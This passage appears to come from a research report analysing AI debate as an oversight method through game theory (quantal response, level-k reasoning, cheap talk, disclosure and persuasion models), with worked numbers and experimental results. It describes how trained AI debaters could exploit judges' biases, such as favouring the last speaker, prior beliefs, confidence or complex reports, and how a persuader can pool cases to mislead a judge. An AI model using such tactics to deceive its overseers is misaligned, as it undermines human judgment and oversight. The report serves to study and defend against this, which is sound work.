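This calculation treats Δ as known. In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs in money, but the strength of an argument has no standard unit. Verdicts alone identify only the product λΔ, so we cannot distinguish a judge with λ = 2 and Δ = 0.5 from one with λ = 0.5 and Δ = 2. Even in the laboratory, the value of λ depends on the units of payoff. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that λ is measured in units of one over payoff, so a λ of 1 when payoffs are in cents becomes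 a λ of 100 when they are in dollars.

One way around the problem is to compare more than two cases. Suppose case A beats case B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under logit, each gap is worth λΔ = 1 and the gaps add up, so A should beat C 88% of the time. This prediction fails if C's style happens to beat A's, as with the technical and emotional lies earlier, and then no single scale of strength will fit the judge's choices.

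Researchers can sometimes estimate λ together with a hidden quantity. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) does this for sellers with unobserved costs, choosing the λ and the cost that together best explain each seller's bids. The auction model helps by specifying how a bid's payoff depends on the cost. A debate has no such formula linking an argument's quality to how strong it looks.

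Estimation is harder when all the players can err, because each player's payoffs depend on the others' mistakes. Researchers can search through the QREs of the game for the one closest to the data. Or they can take the observed frequencies as given, calculate each option's payoff against them, and fit a logit curve to each player separately. Bland and Turocy find that the second method gives systematically different estimates from the first, and that these estimates can be badly misleading in games where players randomise.

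In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) also checked how precise the estimates are. He simulated players with a true λ of 1.5, had them play a simple game 50 times, and estimated λ from the results. Across 100 such simulations, the first method was right on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

### What the laboratory fits found

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to experiments that other researchers had already run, converting the payoffs to 1982 US cents so that the values of λ would be comparable. One was a matching game by Jack Ochs. The row player wins 4 units if both players choose their first option and 1 unit if both choose their second. The column player wins 1 unit if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium the row player chooses the first option half the time and the column player a fifth of the time. Turocy repeated the analysis and obtained the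 same estimates of λ for the blocks where McKelvey and Palfrey reported a finite value:

| Rounds | Row chose first option | Column chose first option | λ, searching the QREs | λ, from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For most of the experiment, row players favoured the option with the large prize, which QRE predicts and the Nash equilibrium rules out. But the estimated λ doesn't rise steadily with practice, and for the last four rounds one method gives an infinite λ (perfect play) while the other gives zero (random choice). In those rounds, row and column players each chose the option that earned less against the other's actual behaviour more than half the time. No positive λ produces that pattern, so each method gave the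 nearest extreme value. With only four rounds of data, the pattern could easily be chance.

McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of λ for two other experiments differ by a factor of five. λ is about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's game, which has four options, and 0.25 for Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's game, which has five. In both games, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in debate.

The most striking evidence for payoff-sensitive errors comes from Goeree and Holt (2001), *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. They had students at the University of Virginia play ten pairs of games for money, each game once. In each pair, behaviour was close to the Nash prediction in one game, but the prediction failed when they changed the payoffs.

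One pair used the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty R to the one who claimed less. It always pays to undercut the other player by a cent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, however small the penalty. When R was 180, the 50 players claimed 201 on average. When R was 5, the same players claimed 280 on average, and nearly 80% of them were at the top of the range. When the penalty is small, a player loses little money by claiming high, and almost none if the other player is expected to claim high too.

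In another pair of games, one player could threaten to punish the other at a cost to themselves. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of opponents ignored the threat, and none of them were punished. When it cost 2 cents, punishment occurred in about a third of the 25 pairs of players. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that spite may explain part of this.

Their matching games show how λ comes out of such data. In the basic version, each player wins 80 cents or 40 cents, and choices were close to 50–50. Goeree and Holt then changed the row player's payoff in the top-left cell from 80 to 320 cents, or to 44. Nash equilibrium predicts that the row player will still choose evenly, but 96% chose the top row in the first case and 8% in the second. The values of λ below follow from what each option earned against the observed choices:

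| Top-left payoff | Player | Better option's advantage | Share choosing it | Implied λ per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320¢ | Row | 11.2¢ | 96% | 0.28 |
| 320¢ | Column | 36.8¢ | 84% | 0.045 |
| 44¢ | Row | 4.8¢ | 92% | 0.51 |
| 44¢ | Column | 33.6¢ | 80% | 0.041 |

These estimates are rough because there were only 25 players in each role, but the column players' λ is almost the same in both games, while the row players' is at least six times as high. Part of the gap may come from the row players' beliefs, since they had no chance to learn what the others would do. If the row players in the 320-cent game expected the column players to split evenly between their two choices, the top row would have looked 120 cents better instead of 11, and the row players' λ would be only 0.026.

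Goeree and Holt's model drops the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. Each player thinks about what the other will do, what the other expects them to do, and so on, with more noise at each step. In a fit to 37 simple games, the noise grew about fourfold per step.

### Does λ carry over?

A single value of λ sometimes works for more than one game. Goeree and colleagues' 2018 primer uses λ = 0.4 for two experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, this predicts that about 22% of players will cooperate, and 20–25% did in the later rounds. In a battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it predicts that about 40% will give way. In the experiment 37% did, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%. But Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ from one experiment to work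 in another with different people and payments.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single error distribution can explain behavior across settings. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) reports that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment. One error distribution explained how claims in a repeated traveler's dilemma changed with the penalty. But a formal test rejected a fixed distribution in a study of auctions, and a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games in another comparison. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

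Experience doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the Nash equilibrium. In a repeated traveler's dilemma experiment, players could claim between 80 and 200. With a penalty of 5, average claims rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, further from the equilibrium of 80.

Stakes and complexity also affect how often people err. People rarely make a 25-cent error when choosing between pennies, but often do when choosing between hundreds of dollars. Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper therefore considers a rule that depends on the ratio of payoffs instead of the difference. Under this rule, a judge would pick the honest side 60% of the time if the strengths were 3 and 2, but only 52% of the time if they were 13 and 12. Under logit, the two debates are equally easy because the difference is 1 in both. If real judges are closer to the ratio rule, adding equally good material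 to both sides makes the verdict noisier. Goeree and Holt also expect the best-fitting noise to differ between games of very different difficulty, and suggest using it to measure a game's complexity. By the same logic, a judge's λ would differ between detective stories and tax law.

Other features of behaviour may carry over from one game to another better than λ does. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added risk aversion to QRE and found similar levels of risk aversion across several games, auctions and lottery choices.

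Recent work has mostly refined the model. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) refits data from twelve games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran with human players. Logit QRE's average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect fit), was 0.0093, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. A more flexible version that lets the players' choices be correlated reduced the error to 0.0040 and fitted best in nine of the twelve games. Plain logit was therefore already fairly close, but its errors were partly systematic. For games with several moves, *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) fits agent QRE alongside a model that combines noisy choices with different depths of reasoning.

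Estimates of λ for AI systems need even more care. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to the play of language models and avoids comparing the results with human estimates. A language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, affects choices in much the same way as λ, and the two effects can't be distinguished in the data. The same problem would arise for an AI judge.

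### Can the model be wrong?

Haile and colleagues prove that QRE in its most general form fits everything and so predicts nothing. For any game and any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, they can construct random shocks with mean zero that make the pattern a QRE. The shocks can be either independent of each other or identically distributed, but the result depends on not requiring both.

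A simple construction in Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper translates easily to debate. Suppose the honest case has a strength of 2 and the lie a strength of 1, and the judge always perceives the honest case correctly. The judge overrates the lie by 2 with 90% probability and underrates it by 18 with 10% probability. The judge's average error is zero, but the lie wins 90% of the time.

Such shocks are plausible for a judge of arguments, though economists may regard them as contrived. A slick lie with a hidden flaw would look better than the truth to most readers but be entirely unconvincing to the few who spot the flaw. Logit rules this out by assuming that the errors on the two sides have the same distribution, so applying it to debate means making a substantive claim about lies.

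Identically distributed, independent shocks are the standard assumption in applied work, and Goeree and colleagues reply that it is enough to give the theory content. Their regular QRE goes further and drops the shocks altogether. It places four conditions directly on behaviour:

- every option has some chance of being chosen;
- small changes in payoffs don't cause jumps in behaviour;
- raising an option's payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely;
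- an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

In one matching game with a large prize in one cell, these conditions exclude five-sixths of possible outcomes without assuming anything about logit or λ. They would also exclude the last block of Ochs's data if that block weren't so short.

M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced in 2018, is another relaxation of the theory. Players still choose better options more often, but their beliefs can be wrong as long as they rank the options in the same order as the truth. It has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a range of behaviour instead of a point. Debaters in an M equilibrium could badly misjudge how noisy the judge is and still be honest more than half the time, provided they realised that honesty was the better option.

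The last of the four conditions, monotonicity, matters most for a judge. It means that if the honest case looks stronger, it wins more than half the time, so honesty is the better strategy when it takes no extra effort. The exact shape of the curve affects only the size of this advantage. But monotonicity is hard to test on a single debate, since some λ will fit any win rate above one half. Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across related games while holding the distribution of errors fixed. The three-way comparison of cases A, B and C is such a test.

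### Predicting a judge nobody has observed

Anyone planning to use debate must predict how new judges will handle new questions. Monotonicity helps predict the direction of a judge's response, but the laboratory fits are a poor guide to its size. McKelvey and Palfrey's finite estimates of λ run from 0.25 to 3.3, a factor of 13. If a developer's guess at a judge's λ could be off by that much, the true value might be 0.2 or 2.6. With Δ = 1, honesty would gain 0.05 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, so a penalty of 0.1 for honesty would reverse the debaters' incentives only in the first.

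It is probably better to skip estimating λ and measure the honest side's win rate directly, with judges, questions and debaters like those in the planned training run. About 370 independent verdicts would estimate a 60% win rate to within five percentage points. The logit curve can then help with modest extrapolation, such as guessing how the win rate would change if the truth edge shrank by half.

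As with the digit classifier, a good average can hide the questions on which lies usually win. Suppose a judge has λ = 2, and the truth edge is +1 on nine questions out of ten but −1 on the tenth, where the lie looks stronger. The honest side wins 80% of debates overall. A researcher who assumed an edge of +1 on every question would estimate λ at 1.4 and expect the honest side to win 80% of debates on each one, but lies win 88% of debates on the tenth. A more careful judge, with λ = 5, would raise the honest side's overall share to 89%, but lies would win 99% of debates on the tenth question.

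## Judges who reason only a few steps ahead: level-k

Some of a judge's errors are systematic rather than random. A judge who never considers the debaters' motives will predictably trust them too much, and similar judges will tend to make the same mistakes. Economists study such errors with level-k models.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

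A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level-0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level-1 and guesses 22. A level-k player best responds to level-(k−1) players. As k increases, the guess approaches 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player believes the others are spread across all lower levels. The number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ. With τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player then expects the others to guess 40 on average, and guesses 27 instead of the 22 that level-k predicts.

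Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13. The average first guess was 36.7 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 27.1 when it was half. Nobody in either version chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or above.

Over four rounds the guesses fell towards 0, but players didn't seem to be reasoning more deeply. They took the previous round's average as their new starting point, and the most common guess was still about two steps below it. A judge might similarly learn from experience to distrust one trick without getting better at anticipating the next.

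Each of Nagel's players made only one first guess, so other explanations are possible. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 people play 16 different games without telling them any results. Each player tried to guess a set multiple of a partner's guess. If the multiple is 0.7 and the partner can choose anything from 100 to 900, a level-1 player expects the partner to guess 500 on average and so guesses 350.

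Of the 88 people, 43 matched the exact guesses of a single type in at least seven games. Each game had at least 200 possible guesses, so this many exact matches is very unlikely to be luck. Of the 43, 20 were level-1, 12 were level-2, 3 were level-3 and 8 played the equilibrium. The 35 people at levels 1 to 3 understood the game and responded precisely to a wrong belief about their partner. The other 45 were harder to classify, and 33 people still had no reliable type after Costa-Gomes and Crawford took into account which information each person had looked up.

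Limited reasoning and random error both seem to matter. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten datasets with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the rest. Level-k and QRE each predicted better than the other on roughly half of the datasets. The best established model overall was quantal level-k, proposed by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994, which combines limited steps of reasoning with quantal response.

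The fitted levels are hard to take literally, though. Camerer and colleagues recommended τ = 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model, but Wright and Leyton-Brown found a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. With τ = 0.55, 58% of people would be choosing at random. That seems too many, and the estimate may be so high because the model has no other way to account for mistakes.

### Believing what people say

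In number games, researchers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. This makes less sense when players send each other messages. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, argues that people who hear a message first try to understand its literal meaning, even if it comes from an enemy. In these games, level-0 senders therefore tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them.

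His main example is D-Day. The Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would invade at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. The two sides had opposite interests, so in a Nash equilibrium the Germans would have ignored the fake army.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models lying with a mixture of level-k players and fully strategic ones. If fully strategic players are common, the messages don't affect the outcome. If they are rare, a fully strategic sender chooses whichever message deceives the most common type of receiver. A well-trained debater is in much the same position as that sender, because training rewards whatever works on the judges the debater meets most often.

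Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tested the model with a game based on stock analysts who recommend shares they privately think are worthless. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a number, which may be a lie. The receiver picks a number and earns most by matching the secret one. The sender earns most if the receiver's pick equals the secret number plus b, which is 0, 1 or 2. Both players know b.

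When b = 2, equilibrium messages carry no information, and the receiver always picks 3. In the experiment, senders exaggerated but still revealed more than they would in equilibrium. Receivers trusted the messages too much and picked higher numbers than the senders' behavior justified. When b was 1 or 2, senders reported a 1 in only 8% of 208 rounds, although the secret number had a 20% chance of being 1.

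Level-k accounts for both of these. A level-1 sender adds b to the true number to exploit a receiver who believes everything. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b, so a level-2 sender adds 2b, and so on. Lafky, Lai and Lim point out that each step removes some, but not all, of the influence of the truthful starting point.

A receiver who trusts the sender too much loses points. Wang and colleagues gave the receiver 110 − 20|S − A|^1.4 points, where S is the secret number and A is the receiver's pick. The table gives the payoffs for a few simple strategies when b = 2, with any number outside the range moved to the nearest end.

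| Receiver's strategy | Average points, truthful sender | Average points, sender adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the message | 110 | 74 |
| Subtract 2 | 74 | 95 |
| Ignore it and pick 3 | 81 | 81 |

Believing an exaggerating sender is worse than not listening at all. But discounting an honest sender's message is just as bad as believing an exaggerated one.

In a similar game in 2006, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang also found more honesty and trust than theory predicts, yet both senders and receivers earned, on average, close to what the equilibrium predicts. The receivers' extra trust did them little harm, presumably because the senders were more honest too. Training may remove whatever truthfulness doesn't help AI debaters win. If it does, a judge with an ordinary amount of trust will do worse against them than against other people.

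The human senders' pupils also dilated more when they told bigger lies. Wang and colleagues calculated that receivers could have earned 16–21% more by inferring the secret number from the senders' messages and eye-tracking data. A judge who reads an AI system's transcript has no physical clues like these.

Later work has confirmed the basic pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of these experiments and reports that senders reveal too much and exaggerate naively, by adding some amount to the true number.

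Adding a second sender doesn't necessarily help. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) experiment, two senders with private preferences sent simultaneous messages to one receiver. Both exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. Models of limited reasoning explained only part of this. However, the senders could only state a position on a scale, whereas debaters can explain what is wrong with each other's claims.

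Banning false statements is not enough either. In an experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report the truth but could make their reports as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading those reports. The receivers may not have considered why a sender would make a simple fact hard to read.

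People can miss this kind of clue even when nobody sends a message. Crawford describes a 2014 experiment by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues in which two players with different private information chose whether to bet against each other. Each player should have realised that the other would be most eager to bet when their own information was favourable. If everyone had followed this reasoning through, there would have been no bets, but about half of the players bet. The judge in the earlier bridge example makes a similar mistake.

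### Two claims that can't both be true

A credulous judge can believe a consultant, but the two sides in a debate contradict each other, so the judge needs some way to choose between them. They might side with whoever spoke last, wrote more or sounded more confident, or with the answer they already believed.

A debater one level above the judge tailors its arguments to that tie-break. If the judge favours the last speaker, the debater saves a new claim for the final turn, when the opponent can't reply. If the judge favours length, the debater pads its arguments. If the judge favours confidence, the debater never admits doubt. If the judge relies on prior belief, the debater gives whatever answer the judge expects.

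Making the judge more suspicious of both debaters doesn't break the tie. Suppose the honest debater has a case worth 7 out of 10 and presents it as a 7, while the liar has a case worth 4 and also presents it as a 7. A judge who believes both sees a tie, and a judge who takes 3 points off each sees another tie, at 4. The suspicious judge reaches the right answer only if the honest debater also exaggerates and claims a 10, which the judge reduces to 7 against the liar's 4. The judge's suspicion therefore makes accurate reporting a losing strategy. Once the liar also claims a 10, the ratings carry no information.

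The truth can even mislead someone who is suspicious. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao has to choose between two escape routes and sees campfires along one. He decides the fires are a bluff to scare him away, takes that road and runs into an ambush. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao was reasoning at level 2 and his pursuer at level 3.

### The last word

Suppose 30% of judges side with whoever speaks last, and the other 70% pick the honest side 80% of the time whatever the order. If the honest debater speaks last, it wins

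0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%

of debates. If it speaks first, it wins only 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%.

The last-word judges reduce the advantage of honesty, but they don't make lying the better strategy. Suppose the careful judges toss a coin when both debaters are honest or both lie. Against a liar, the first speaker wins 35% of the time by lying and 56% by being honest. This gain of 21 percentage points is the same for the last speaker and against an honest opponent. Without any last-word judges, it would be 30 points. Honesty remains dominant as long as some judges are careful, because a debater can't win the last-word judges' votes by changing its answer.

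Judges who rely on prior belief are more dangerous for this reason. If 30% of judges vote for the answer they already believed, and that answer is false, an honest debater still beats a liar 56% of the time. But if the honest debater gave the false answer too, it would win half the time, so honesty raises its chance of winning by only 6 percentage points. If more than 37.5% of judges voted this way, lying would be the dominant strategy. Confidence may cause a similar problem, since an honest debater can't always match a liar's certainty without overstating its case.

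The gap between 86% and 56% is easier to remove. Assigning the order at random gives the honest side a 71% chance before the order is known, although one debater still has an advantage in each debate. Running two debates, one in each order, and averaging the rewards gives neither debater an advantage from the order. Developers could also subtract 15 percentage points from the last speaker's reward and add them to the first speaker's.

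The debaters could also write their closing statements without seeing each other's. Nobody would then have the last word, but the 30% of judges who used it to break ties would need another rule. If they toss a coin, the honest side wins 71% of the time. If they choose the more confident debater, their decision depends on who sounds surer instead of who speaks last. Adding more turns doesn't help, because someone still speaks last.

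A warning to the judges could work, but it is hard to get right. If half of the last-word judges overcorrect and side with the first speaker, the two groups cancel out. If all of them do, the honest side wins 86% of the time when it speaks first and 56% when it speaks last.

None of these changes gets the honest side back to 80%, because 30% of the votes still don't depend on the truth. To reach 80%, developers have to identify the last-word judges. They could ask each judge to decide both versions of a debate, then discard the verdicts of anyone who sided with the last speaker both times. If the careful judges give the same answer twice, the remaining verdicts favour the honest side 80% of the time. This takes twice as much human effort, and judges who remember the first version may not judge the second one afresh.

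### Why more judges may not help

If the 30% of judges who follow the last speaker tossed a coin instead, the honest side would win 71% of debates in either order. Last-word judges produce the same average when the order is random, so a large panel can distinguish the two populations but an overall win rate can't.

Suppose 40% of judges are unreliable. If these judges toss coins, the honest side wins 68% of the time with one judge and over 99.9% of the time with a majority vote of 101 judges. If they instead side with the last speaker and the honest debater speaks first, the honest side wins 48% of the time with one judge and only about 34% with the panel, because majority voting magnifies a small disadvantage. If half of the panel sees each speaking order, the honest side is again almost certain to win.

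### How far the model applies to judges

Testing a group of judges with number games probably wouldn't predict how they would handle debates, because Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found in 2015 that people's levels shift between games. Even a small change to a game can matter. When Hsieh and Wang reduced the sender-receiver game to three possible secret numbers, play moved closer to equilibrium and more senders appeared to be level-2. A judge might similarly be alert to a debater's motives in a short debate and forget about them in a long technical one.

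The model also depends on what researchers assume about level 0. Researchers can reasonably assume that level-0 players choose at random in number games and believe the messages they receive in communication games, but neither assumption determines what a credulous judge does when two messages contradict each other. Researchers who chose that rule after seeing the verdicts could explain almost any result, so they have to specify it in advance for the test to be fair.

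Judging also differs from playing the beauty contest, because a judge is trying to find out what is true, not to predict other people. Receivers in the sender-receiver games see only a number, but a judge sees reasons, can check some of them, and hears from an opponent who wants to expose mistakes. The experiments are therefore most relevant to claims that the judge can't check and to the final turn, which the opponent can't answer.

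Developers can measure last-word voting without knowing any judge's level by running debates with known answers in both speaking orders and comparing the honest side's win rates. In the example, the honest side wins 86% of the time when it speaks last and 56% when it speaks first, so the share of last-word judges is the difference, 30%. Dividing 56% by the remaining 70% gives the careful judges' accuracy, 80%. If some judges favour the first speaker, however, the difference gives only the share of last-word judges minus the share of first-word judges.

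## Competing persuaders before an imperfect audience

A judge who is too trusting does badly against a single speaker with a stake in the verdict. The obvious remedy is to add a second speaker who wants the opposite verdict. Economists studied when this works long before AI debate, mostly with courts and markets in mind. Many of their models assume that speakers can hide facts but can't fake them.

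### Hidden facts and opposed interests

Suppose a sender knows a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show it to a receiver or stay silent, but can't misreport it. The receiver tries to guess the number, and the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible.

A sophisticated receiver treats silence as bad news. A sender with a 5 would show it, so silence means the number is at most 4. But then a sender with a 4 would show it too, and the same reasoning continues down to 1. Economists call this unravelling. A naive receiver learns nothing from silence and guesses 3, so senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent.

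If a second sender also knows the number but wants a low guess, that sender will show a 1 or a 2, and the first sender will show a 4 or a 5. If the number is 3, the naive guess is right anyway. The receiver is therefore always correct, despite still being naive.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between persuaders may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the issue and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough to produce the right decision, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a naive decision-maker is about to make the wrong decision, anyone who prefers the right one and can prove the facts that lead to it will do so, and the wrong decision can't be an equilibrium.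 Debate provides this incentive because the honest debater always wants to overturn a wrong verdict.

But a sender who wants to reveal a fact also has to know it. Suppose only the first sender knows the number, and it is 1. The naive receiver guesses 3, and the second sender has nothing to show. Sophistication helps only if the receiver is sure that the first sender knows the number. If there is an even chance that the first sender doesn't, they may be silent out of ignorance, and a perfectly rational receiver guesses about 2.6. A debate has the same problem if only the dishonest debater knows about a fatal flaw in its own argument.

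### Reading too little into silence

Most people are neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005 to describe the range in between. A cursed player knows how often others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because they ignore what the lower bids reveal about the item's value.

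The parameter χ measures the neglect. After seeing an action, a cursed player's belief is a weighted average, with weight 1 − χ on the correct inference and χ on what they believed beforehand. In the game with one sender, suppose χ = 0.6. Senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, so the hidden number is 1.5 on average. The receiver guesses

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4.

When two informed senders want opposite things, χ doesn't matter, because one of them prefers to show the number whenever it differs from what the receiver would guess after silence.

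Competition can help even when the senders don't have opposite interests in the same fact. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) had 173 people play the number game for 30 rounds without feedback. In one version, a receiver faced a single sender; in the other, two senders each had their own number, and the receiver picked a favourite, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. The table shows how often senders revealed each number.

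| Number | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Receivers got no better at interpreting silence when there were two senders, but they earned more because they had to interpret it less often. However, Sheth also describes a 2017 auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition made sellers disclose more but left buyers no better off, because the buyers' bids didn't allow for the sellers' selective disclosure.

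In a debate, the opponent can point out a suspicious silence, such as the silence about the last bolt in the earlier bridge example. But accusing an opponent of hiding something is easy. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which one party can cross-examine the other to suggest that it withheld information. They find that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

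### Naive and biased juries

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models litigants who can gather the same kind of statistical evidence, pay to produce it, and show a jury only the favourable part. The jury starts with a biased prior belief and naively treats the selection as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence.

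A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine fails 60% of tests, each test costs $8, and the jury awards the plaintiff a share of $1,000 equal to its estimate of the failure rate. The plaintiff shows only failures and the defendant only successes. Finding a failure costs the plaintiff about $13 on average ($8/0.6), and finding a success costs the defendant $20 ($8/0.4).

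Let F and S be the numbers of failures and successes in the jury's mind, including some imaginary ones that represent its prior belief. The jury's estimate is F/(F + S). Each side adds evidence until one more result costs as much as it gains:

1,000 × S/(F + S)² = 8/0.6 for the plaintiff,

1,000 × F/(F + S)² = 8/0.4 for the defendant.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives F/S = 0.6/0.4, so the jury's estimate is exactly 60%.

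The jury's bias changes how much each side has to spend on evidence but not the verdict, because the equations give F = 18 and S = 12 whatever the jury's prior belief. If the jury starts with five imaginary results of each kind, the plaintiff shows 13 failures and the defendant shows 7 successes. If it starts with 2 failures and 8 successes, the plaintiff shows 16 failures and the defendant shows 4 successes.

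This stops working if the jury's bias is too strong. A jury that starts with 2 failures and 18 successes in mind already counts more successes than the defendant would pay to produce, so the defendant presents no evidence and the jury's estimate ends at 51%. It also requires both sides to have equal costs per test. If the plaintiff's tests cost twice as much as the defendant's, a mildly biased jury's estimate falls to 43%.

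Kobayashi and Froeb were more cautious about adversarial evidence in a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000). It compares a court that relies on each party's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is impartial, and neither system is always better.

### One persuader and a noisy judge

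The baseline for judging what competition adds is how much a single persuader can achieve. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender has the unusual power to commit in advance to a policy for what to report in each situation, and the receiver knows the policy.

In the standard example, which Chen and Lin (2023) work through in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can do better by reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The reports are then

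0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%

Half of the defendants labeled "guilty" really are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the verdicts and, by assumption, convicts. The judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

This policy leaves no margin for error. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a seller who uses a similar policy to persuade a buyer to take about two-thirds of the apples in a batch, although only a third are good. If the buyer thinks 32% are good instead of 33.3%, they buy none.

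A judge who responds quantally convicts only half the time after a "guilty" report that is 50% reliable. Applying the logit formula to this example, with a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, gives the prosecutor's best policy at each level of precision:

| Judge's precision | Reliability of a "guilty" report | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 75% | 41% | 66% |
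| λ = 5 | 68% | 38% | 83% |
| λ = 20 | 58% | 50% | 78% |
| Perfect | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The judge's random errors hurt this prosecutor, and moderate errors help the judge. A judge with λ = 5 makes better decisions than a perfect one, because the prosecutor has to offer more reliable reports to get a conviction.

Feng and colleagues prove the general version for a receiver with two options and a sender who always wants the same one. At every level of the receiver's precision, the sender can do best by pooling the favourable cases with some unfavourable ones and revealing the rest. The less rational the receiver, the more the sender reveals. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's precision, the pooling policy for a perfectly rational receiver earns at least half of the best payoff. But if the sender's payoff also depends on the truth, no policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best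 payoff at all levels of precision.

A judge's errors can also help a sender with a weak case. If only 10% of defendants are guilty, a perfect judge convicts at most 20% of the time, while a judge with λ = 1 convicts 31% of the time without hearing any evidence.

Small errors make little difference either way. Chen and Lin consider receivers who may choose any option whose expected payoff is within γ of the best. They prove that the sender's best achievable payoff changes by at most

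γ/(μΔ),

where μ is the probability of the least likely state and Δ is the smallest amount the receiver can lose by choosing wrongly in a known state. This covers both the receiver whose errors are worst for the sender and the one whose errors are best. The theorem requires each state to have a single best option and each option to be best in some state. In the prosecutor's case, μ is 0.3 and Δ is 1, so γ = 0.03 changes the conviction rate by at most 10 percentage points. The actual range is narrower, from about 58% to 62%. The bound is useless for a judge as noisy as the one with λ = 5.

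The proof changes the sender's policy so that, with a small probability, it recommends whatever is truly best for the receiver, which makes every recommendation safer to follow. Yang and Zhang prove that no fast algorithm can find the sender's exact best policy in general unless P = NP, though fast methods exist when there are few states or few options. This difficulty offers debate only limited protection, since training needs to find only some policy that exploits the judge.

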